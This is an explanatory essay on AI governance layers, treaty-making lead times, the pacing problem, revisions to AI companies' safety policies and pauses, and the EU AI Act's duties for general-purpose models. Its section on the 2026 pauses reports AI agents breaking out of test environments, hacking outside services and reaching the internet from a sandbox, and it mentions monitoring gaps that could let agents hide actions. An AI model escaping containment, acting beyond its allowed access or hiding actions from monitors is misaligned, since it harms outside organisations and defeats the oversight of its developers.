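# Layered rules for AI: company pledges, regulation, statutes, treaties, embargoes and moratoria, and why they take so long to build

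## The four layers of rules and how their building time is measured

AI governance is the collection of rules, institutions and working habits by which people try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) includes laws, regulations, voluntary standards, industry norms and the practices of single companies in the term. The rules fall into four layers according to who makes them. A company can set a rule for itself (a self-commitment), a public authority can issue one under its existing powers (administrative regulation), a legislature can pass one (a statute), and states can agree on one in writing (a treaty). The layers differ greatly in the consequences of breaking a rule and in how long a rule takes to make.

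Nine cases can be compared on both counts. Seven concern AI or the chips it runs on: the safety commitments of AI companies, the EU AI Act, the AI laws of American states, export controls on chips, the Council of Europe's AI convention, the talks on autonomous weapons, and draft treaties to cap or halt the most capable models. The other two concern older technologies. One covers the moratoria on recombinant DNA research and nuclear tests, and the other covers the treaties on the ozone layer and nuclear non-proliferation.

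### Who makes the rule, and who can drop it

A developer makes a self-commitment when it promises to test each new model for dangerous abilities and to hold back any model that fails. The promise covers only that company. Its management can rewrite or abandon it at will, and a company that breaks it loses some reputation and perhaps some staff and customers. Companies also organise jointly, as in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. The argument for letting companies lead is mostly about information. Schiff points out that private firms do most of the leading research, can pay for the best experts, and know their own data and model designs. But they also have an interest in rules that suit them and hamper new entrants.

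In administrative regulation, an agency writes rules that bind everyone under its jurisdiction, such as the requirement that American companies get a licence before shipping their most advanced AI chips to China. The agency can change a rule without a new law, and so can the next government's appointees. Courts can strike a rule down if the agency has exceeded its powers. Offenders risk fines, the loss of licences or prosecution. This layer also includes guidance without penalties, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

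Although officially titled a "Regulation", the EU AI Act is a statute because the European Parliament and the member states' governments passed it and it applies across the Union. Regulators and courts enforce statutes, usually through fines or orders. Statutes are slow to build and hard to discard because passing one, or changing its core, takes a round of legislation.

A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's AI convention, which states began to sign in 2024, binds governments. They must then pass or adapt domestic law to bind companies. Changing a treaty requires its parties to agree, and no police force enforces it. If a state breaches it, the other parties can protest, retaliate, or be released from their own duties. The layers therefore depend on one another. A treaty applies to an AI laboratory through a statute, the statute may leave the details to an agency, and the agency may well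 rely on tests that the laboratories invented.

A moratorium halts an activity for a set time or until some condition holds, and an embargo bans the supply of certain goods or technology to certain buyers. Either can come from any of the four layers, so they are not counted as separate layers here. A single company can stop training its largest models for a month, a legislature can forbid such training for two years, and a group of states can agree to forbid it wherever they govern. A firm may refuse to sell to a country, a government may deny the export licence, and the parties to a treaty may agree to trade only among themselves. Readers therefore learn little from the word "moratorium" unless they also know who declared the halt and who can end it.

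Lawyers also divide rules into soft and hard law. In the plain sense, soft law has no legal force (a summit declaration, a code of conduct) and hard law is legally binding. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, use a finer measure with three parts: how strictly a rule obliges, how precise it is, and how far its makers have delegated interpretation and enforcement to a third party such as a court. A rule gets softer as any of the three weakens, so a treaty with vague duties and no court is fairly soft even though it is legally binding. Abbott and Snidal stress that states, firms and activists often prefer softer forms, so a soft rule doesn't necessarily mean that negotiations failed.

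### How a treaty comes to bind

The rules for making treaties are set out in a treaty, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published in full (1980). It defines a treaty as any written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title.

The process starts with adoption, when the negotiators settle the text. By default, every state that took part in the drafting must consent. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Some forums decide by consensus, which lets one objecting state block a text indefinitely.

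States then sign the treaty. A signature can bind a state outright if the treaty provides for that, but many treaties also require ratification. Until a signatory ratifies such a treaty, its only duty is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty ends once it makes clear that it will not join. A state consents to the obligations by ratifying, often after a vote in its parliament. States that never signed can usually accede instead, with the same effect. A state may attach a reservation, which excludes or alters certain provisions for that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation contradicts the treaty's purpose.

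A treaty may bind nobody even after some states have ratified it. It usually enters into force after a number of ratifications set in its text, and if the text sets no terms for entry into force, every negotiating state has to consent first. Britain ratified the Vienna Convention on 25 June 1971, but the convention did not enter into force until 27 January 1980. States concluded a companion treaty, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations*, on 21 March 1986, and it was still not in force in July 2024, thirty-eight years later.

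Negotiating states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for ratifications. Unless they agree otherwise, though, a state can end provisional application for itself by giving notice that it does not intend to join.

### Questions to put to any rule

Seven questions can describe the design of a rule, whether it is a company's policy or a treaty: what it regulates, at what threshold it starts to apply, who verifies that people keep it, what consequences a breach has, how its makers update it, what happens to outsiders, and how a party leaves.

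Schiff describes a trade-off in scope. Narrow targets, such as algorithmic bias or privacy, translate fairly well into metrics and audits, but they miss harms that no single system causes, such as damage to social cohesion or widening global inequality. Compute thresholds raise a similar difficulty. They apply a rule to models trained with more than a stated amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Companies can tell whether such a rule covers them, but the threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get more from the same computation. One proposal that Schiff reports would name the relevant features (number of parameters, data set size and computation used) without fixing numbers. The rule would then last longer, but companies would be unsure whether it applied to them.

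Verification can consist of tests before release, independent audits, incident reports or channels for whistleblowers. All of these cost money, and they tend to achieve little unless a reward or a punishment follows. For treaties, the available punishment is to suspend or end the treaty itself. Under the text that the Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed, the other parties may do either after a material breach if they are unanimous, and a specially affected party may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If the breach radically changes the position of every party, as a breach of an arms control treaty might, any other party may suspend its own obligations. So when one state breaks a promise of restraint, the others may give up restraint too. That prospect may deter a breach, but once a party acts on it, the treaty no longer limits the danger it was meant to limit.

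The convention's default rules on updating, outsiders and exit are awkward for a technology that changes quickly, so it matters a great deal whether drafters use their freedom to write different terms. An amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so an old and a new version can apply at the same time. A treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent, except where the rule has become international custom. A treaty capping AI training would therefore leave non-parties free to carry on, and the parties would need some other way to put pressure on them, such as trade. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, parties generally can't leave unless the drafters meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then they must give twelve months' notice, whereas a company can leave its own policy by publishing a new one.

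### Six dates and the lead time

Six dates record how long a rule took to build. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is a useful example because its dates are so far apart. Work on it began in 1949, according to Wikipedia's article on the convention. The final act of the United Nations conference on the convention records that the General Assembly decided on 5 December 1966 to call the conference, and later set the first session for March 1968.

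| Date | What counts | Vienna Convention |
|---|---|---|
| First formal proposal | Someone in a position to start the procedure puts the rule forward | 1949 |
| Start of drafting or talks | Work on a text begins | 1949; conference from March 1968 |
| Adoption | The makers settle the text | 23 May 1969 |
| Entry into force | The rule takes legal effect | 27 January 1980 |
| First day of enforceability | Someone can act against a breach | 27 January 1980, between the parties |
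| First enforcement action | Someone does act: a fine, an order, a lawsuit, a sanction | No body has the task of punishing breaches |

Lead time runs from the first formal proposal to the first day the rule is enforceable. For the Vienna Convention, that was about thirty-one years. The conference took only two sessions, in 1968 and 1969, but more than ten of those years came after the negotiators had finished the text.

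The weak point of the measure is its starting date. Treating the 1966 resolution as the first proposal gives the same treaty a lead time of thirteen years. Counting from the earliest formal step is stricter, and it leaves out the speeches and articles that often come years before. Lead time also measures only speed, and a rule made quickly may have little substance.

At the other layers, some of the dates coincide or never arrive. A company's policy usually takes effect on the day the company adopts it, and may never become enforceable, since outsiders often have no legal means to enforce it. A statute can be in force for a year or more before its duties apply or any authority can impose a fine, so entry into force and enforceability need separate lines. If a rule is not yet enforceable, its lead time is still running, and the time elapsed so far is only a minimum.

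### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Long lead times matter more because technology keeps changing. Gary Marchant, a legal scholar at Arizona State University, gave the standard account of this "pacing problem" in his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that technologies are developing ever faster while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures are gridlocked, regulation has ossified and courts take years. This leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight.

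The introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) recounts one of Marchant's examples, a US law on smog. Congress tied the law's clean-air requirements to an ozone standard and made no allowance for changes in that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. Enforcing the requirements unaltered after an update would have been absurd. The problem was less slowness than a law written as if knowledge would not change. Marchant's suggested remedies include sunset clauses (which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it), compulsory reviews, faster rule-making, self-regulation, and broad principles in place of detailed prescriptions. Some of these gain speed by moving decisions from legislatures to agencies or companies, whose rules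 are easier to change and easier to drop. A later example comes from AI, which European policymakers had worked on for years when generative AI became popular in late 2022. Schiff writes that this largely blindsided them.

A faster legislature would still face the problem that David Collingridge posed in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later the harms were obvious, but changing the car meant also changing the many technologies that had come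 to depend on it. Collingridge called these two difficulties the prediction horn and the control horn of the dilemma.

When a rule has a long lead time, its drafters may fix the text while they still know little about the technology, and the rule may become enforceable only after industries and habits have settled around it.

Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict better, so he advised making decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect much of his advice, such as keeping several technical options open and managing how technologies become entrenched. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that if early ignorance is as deep as Collingridge claimed, nobody can work out how much flexibility is worth buying. He thinks ignorance comes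 in degrees, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. That seems right, and it leaves room for early rules where a new technology threatens familiar kinds of harm.

The record since Collingridge wrote supports a milder version of his claim. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (*UCLA Law Review*) reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension between knowledge and control real but often manageable. Regulators did well with new technologies that caused harm in known physical ways, such as through pollutants from combustion. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where competent organisations run standardised equipment and build precaution into design and training. They have done worse with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that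 depend on how people and governments react, and with diffuse, loosely defined capabilities.

AI seems to resemble both the difficult cases and the easier ones. As in the difficult cases, its capabilities are general and their uses are hard to foresee, but frontier models (the most capable of their time) are trained at a small number of companies and data centres, which ought to make control easier. Even in the article's more hopeful cases, regulation often came late, for example after millions of dirty cars were already on the road. It could catch up only because the damage in the meantime was neither sudden nor irreversible.

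## Company safety commitments and their revision, 2023 to 2026

AI companies wrote most of the early rules for frontier models, at first because the US government asked them to. In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the terms. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study the risks to society,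 and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it applied to no existing product. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. The White House set out the commitments in three pages and created no way to monitor compliance.

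### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They searched for material the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two team members then independently scored each company on every indicator, for a total of 480 pairs. They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

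The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports are consistent with the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the US government access to non-public information about their models.

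A zero means the team found no public evidence, and a company that guards its weights well has a decent reason not to publish its methods. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Some of the high marks are also generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated content, in many cases because they made no audio or image models. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would presumably do anyway to sell them. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that outsiders could not tell whether the companies kept their commitments than that the companies broke them.

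### How an if-then commitment works

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a more demanding text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

Anthropic already had such a framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had published on 19 September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. These frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which work in four steps:

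1. The company names a capability threshold, for example a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon.
2. It evaluates its models to find out whether any of them has reached the threshold.
3. If one has, the company must put a stricter set of safeguards in place.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, it pauses training or holds the model back until they are.

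When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it explained that it had wanted a way to deal with risks that did not exist when it wrote the rules but could emerge quickly. A company can make a conditional promise of this kind years ahead, and the promise requires little of the company unless the dangerous ability appears.

Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Evaluators had found that the model might be able to help novices build bioweapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). By then Anthropic had built classifiers, programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic never reached the fourth step.

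Evaluation turned out to be the weak step. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. The results of a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported were also ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such trials finish. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution, but found that its own uncertainty about the risk was a poor argument for asking rivals and governments to act.

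Anthropic also changed some of its terms as its models approached the threshold. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would give early warning of the next level. Obsolete reported that the policy in force when Claude Opus 4 was released contained broad ASL-4 thresholds but no such tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. In the month of the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the weights. Its stated reason was that the bioweapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and much less from theft.

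### What replaced the pledge to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes Anthropic's original policy, which said that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. At first, the policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that the second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

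Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. It separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves appears only in the recommendations for the industry.

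Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own measures match theirs. Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

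Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for what it removed. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, sets out the overall danger from its models and the reasons for going ahead. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its models are safe. Williams and Freund note that outside review of a Risk Report becomes compulsory only if a model meets a very high capability threshold and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report.

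Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: ambiguous evaluations, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level safeguards that no company could build alone. For the last reason, it cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged its own strictest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible". Anthropic's underlying worry was that if one developer paused while its competitors continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, the company gave Business Insider a shorter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

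Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, stresses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to change the policy and had flagged an exception in case rivals were careless, though he grants that readers easily got a different impression. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

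Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support most of it. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Their reading seems fair, since the old pledge was weaker than it looked but did make releasing an unsafe model embarrassing.

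### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI nonetheless paused some training within months of that revision. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. Besides the breach, OpenAI was responding to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra,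 might reach the "Critical" level for cyber attack in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. The company found the incidents by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026). That summer it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

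OpenAI paused again in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* (2026) reports that an agent in training had got online from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI then used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet.

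OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after the 11-day pause, according to the company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026), and it now trains its frontier models without internet access. It did not announce the resumption until 23 October, three weeks later. No one outside the company confirmed that the repairs worked. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several holes in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every hole affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

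On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted this. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Version 3.0 of its policy does not seem to have required any of this, since by Amodei's account the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

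In all these cases the company chose the trigger, scope and end date, and outsiders learned of them mainly from its announcements. An outside organisation can learn more if a company chooses to give it access. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic voluntarily invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff, and that METR estimated the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

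### The White House Accord and OpenAI's proposal

Two attempts to widen these promises followed the September pause. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it has no legal force, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which made nobody responsible for checking compliance.

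The other attempt came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, a few hours after Amodei's announcement on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposes two principles for the industry. Developers should limit how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) can exceed human intelligence, and relax the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people can still monitor what the model does.

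Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten probability has a perplexity of 10. The measure takes little compute and is continuous, but it has weaknesses as the basis for a shared limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Altman and Brockman also do not explain what perplexity would correspond to a given margin over human intelligence.

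They also do not specify a number for the first limit, who would verify it or the consequence for exceeding it. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said its details would matter a lot. Amodei wants a law that would let public agencies block training or deployment, while OpenAI's plan depends on agreement between the companies.

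### What a lone pause costs

Both companies argue for common rules on the grounds that a firm that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals, while everyone shares the gain in safety. There is certainly some disadvantage, since a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. In August it had estimated that its new monitoring, a continuing expense, used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference (the running of models) that it watched.

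Still, OpenAI and Anthropic paused without knowing whether their rivals would do the same, so the claim can't mean that no company will ever stop alone. It better explains why the pauses were short. They lasted days or weeks, and in most cases the company had a known fault to repair. The pause in Anthropic's old policy would have lasted until the safeguards were ready, however long that took, and nobody yet knows how to build some of the safeguards that the higher levels might need. A company can probably stop for two weeks to fix its network, but it would find it much harder to wait for researchers to solve an open problem while its rivals keep training.

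How much a company loses by holding back also depends on who would be harmed if it carried on. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and another escape would have damaged its own business. A company has selfish reasons to prevent such accidents, but less reason to hold back to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Anthropic designed its policy for that kind of catastrophe.

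Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The company had been on the stock market for only eleven days, and a single day's price has many causes, so the rise is weak evidence of what falling behind over a year would cost.

Anthropic's further claim, that the world would be less safe if a careful developer fell behind, is harder to test. It depends on how much the developer's safety research and influence are worth compared with the time gained by slowing down, and any company can believe itself to be the careful one. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they say the argument leaves out a benefit of actually stopping, which is that it would give governments a credible signal of danger and might push them to act. A report that admits to unacceptable risk while the company keeps deploying would have much less effect.

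Pledges nonetheless have advantages over law. They can spread quickly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within a few months of its first policy. Companies can also correct a rule that proves to work badly. Anthropic first scheduled full evaluations every three months, but extended the interval to six after finding that its teams were rushing them at the expense of better methods. A pledge may also outlast a government measure. The White House commitments remained in place after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

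But the same freedom let Anthropic remove the pause, and people who had relied on that promise had no say. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's own governance bodies. Anthropic then issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of the policy by the end of May 2026. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that such policies make effective regulation easier, but that voluntary action is not enough. Some American states and the EU have since made parts of the frameworks legal duties. Anthropic addresses those duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

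### Dates

| Date | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | Anthropic's pledge to pause | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First formal proposal | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Start of drafting or talks | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Adoption | July 2023 | May 2024 | 19 September 2023 | 29 September 2026 |
| Entry into force | July 2023 | May 2024 | 19 September 2023 | 29 September 2026 |
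| First day of enforceability | None | None | None; dropped 24 February 2026 | None |
| First enforcement action | None | None | None | None |

None of these promises has a finished lead time. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted 29 months.

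## The EU AI Act: a statute completed by codes, standards and delegated acts

The EU AI Act turns several of the companies' voluntary promises, such as testing the strongest models for catastrophic risks, into legal duties. The statute doesn't spell out in detail what companies must do. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for the makers of general-purpose models, and standards bodies are still writing technical standards for risky uses of AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, issues guidelines and can change certain parts of the Act. The legislature therefore doesn't have to settle every technical question, but the law depends on documents that may arrive late. In 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's central duties because some of these documents were late.

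### From white paper to enforcement

The Commission outlined a possible law in a white paper in February 2020 and proposed one in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It would have banned a few uses, imposed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants, and required chatbot providers to ensure that people knew they were talking to an AI. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which are hard to classify by use because they can do many tasks.

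The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, included a first version of such rules in its position in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT. The European Parliament added much fuller duties in June 2023. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough for these models. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding duties, with a code of practice to supply the detail, and Parliament and the Council signed the Act on 13 June 2024.

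The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties began in stages. Under the original timetable in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), bans were to apply from 2 February 2025, duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, most other duties from 2 August 2026, and the remainder from 2 August 2027.

The Commission could not investigate or fine the makers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). For a year before that, these companies had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce, and it could see their models only if they agreed. OpenAI offered access to a new model during that time, but Anthropic had not given EU institutions access to Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Commission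 would secure access if needed once its powers began.

### Duties on general-purpose models

The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model and markets it under its own name. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build products on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that these duties normally apply even when a company offers its model only inside its own product, because building the model into a system offered to others counts as placing it on the market. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

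Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers they must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber attack, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Providers must also document their safety tests, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents.

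A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to judge in advance, the Commission presumes under *Article 51, EU AI Act* that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would use 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the provider would have to notify the Commission. The provider may argue that its model still poses too little risk to warrant the stricter duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

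Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, so the legislators required the Commission to amend this one when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission does so by a delegated act, a rule that changes non-essential parts of a statute under a power that the legislature grants and can revoke.

*Article 97*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the new threshold and notifies Parliament and the Council. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the change becomes law. A new threshold could therefore take effect within three to six months of its adoption, while the Act took more than three years to pass.

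Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time. Otherwise it lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either objects. This is a sensible answer to the problem with the American smog law, which made no allowance for a changing standard, but it works only if the Commission acts. A higher threshold would free some companies from the stricter duties and a lower one would extend those duties to others, so either change is likely to meet resistance.

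### What signing the code of practice gives a company

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but it does not specify how. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, therefore appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of a code. More than 1,000 participants contributed, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Work began in September 2024 and went through three public drafts. The experts delivered the final text in July 2025, about two months late and only three weeks before the duties started to apply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk.

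The Commission and the member states then judged the code adequate, so companies could use it as evidence that they comply. Signatories know what the AI Office will look for, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets fines.

But signing a code does not give a company immunity. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that the codes have limited legal effect and do not create a "presumption of conformity". A company gets that presumption by following an official European standard, and the authorities must then treat the company as compliant until they can show otherwise. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a binding legal act.

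Soares names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI, which she lists as X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta still has every duty in the Act. Refusing to sign the code gives a company some freedom to choose its own methods, but it must show the Commission that they are an adequate way to comply, which takes more argument than signing would. In practice, the code is the benchmark for those methods too. Mätzler, who represents GPAI providers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

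### Late standards and the 2026 postponement

The rules for high-risk systems depend on technical standards in much the same way. The Act requires providers of these systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. But it does not specify how accurate a program for screening job applicants must be, or what test would prove it. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for turning these duties into procedures that a company can follow and an auditor can check.

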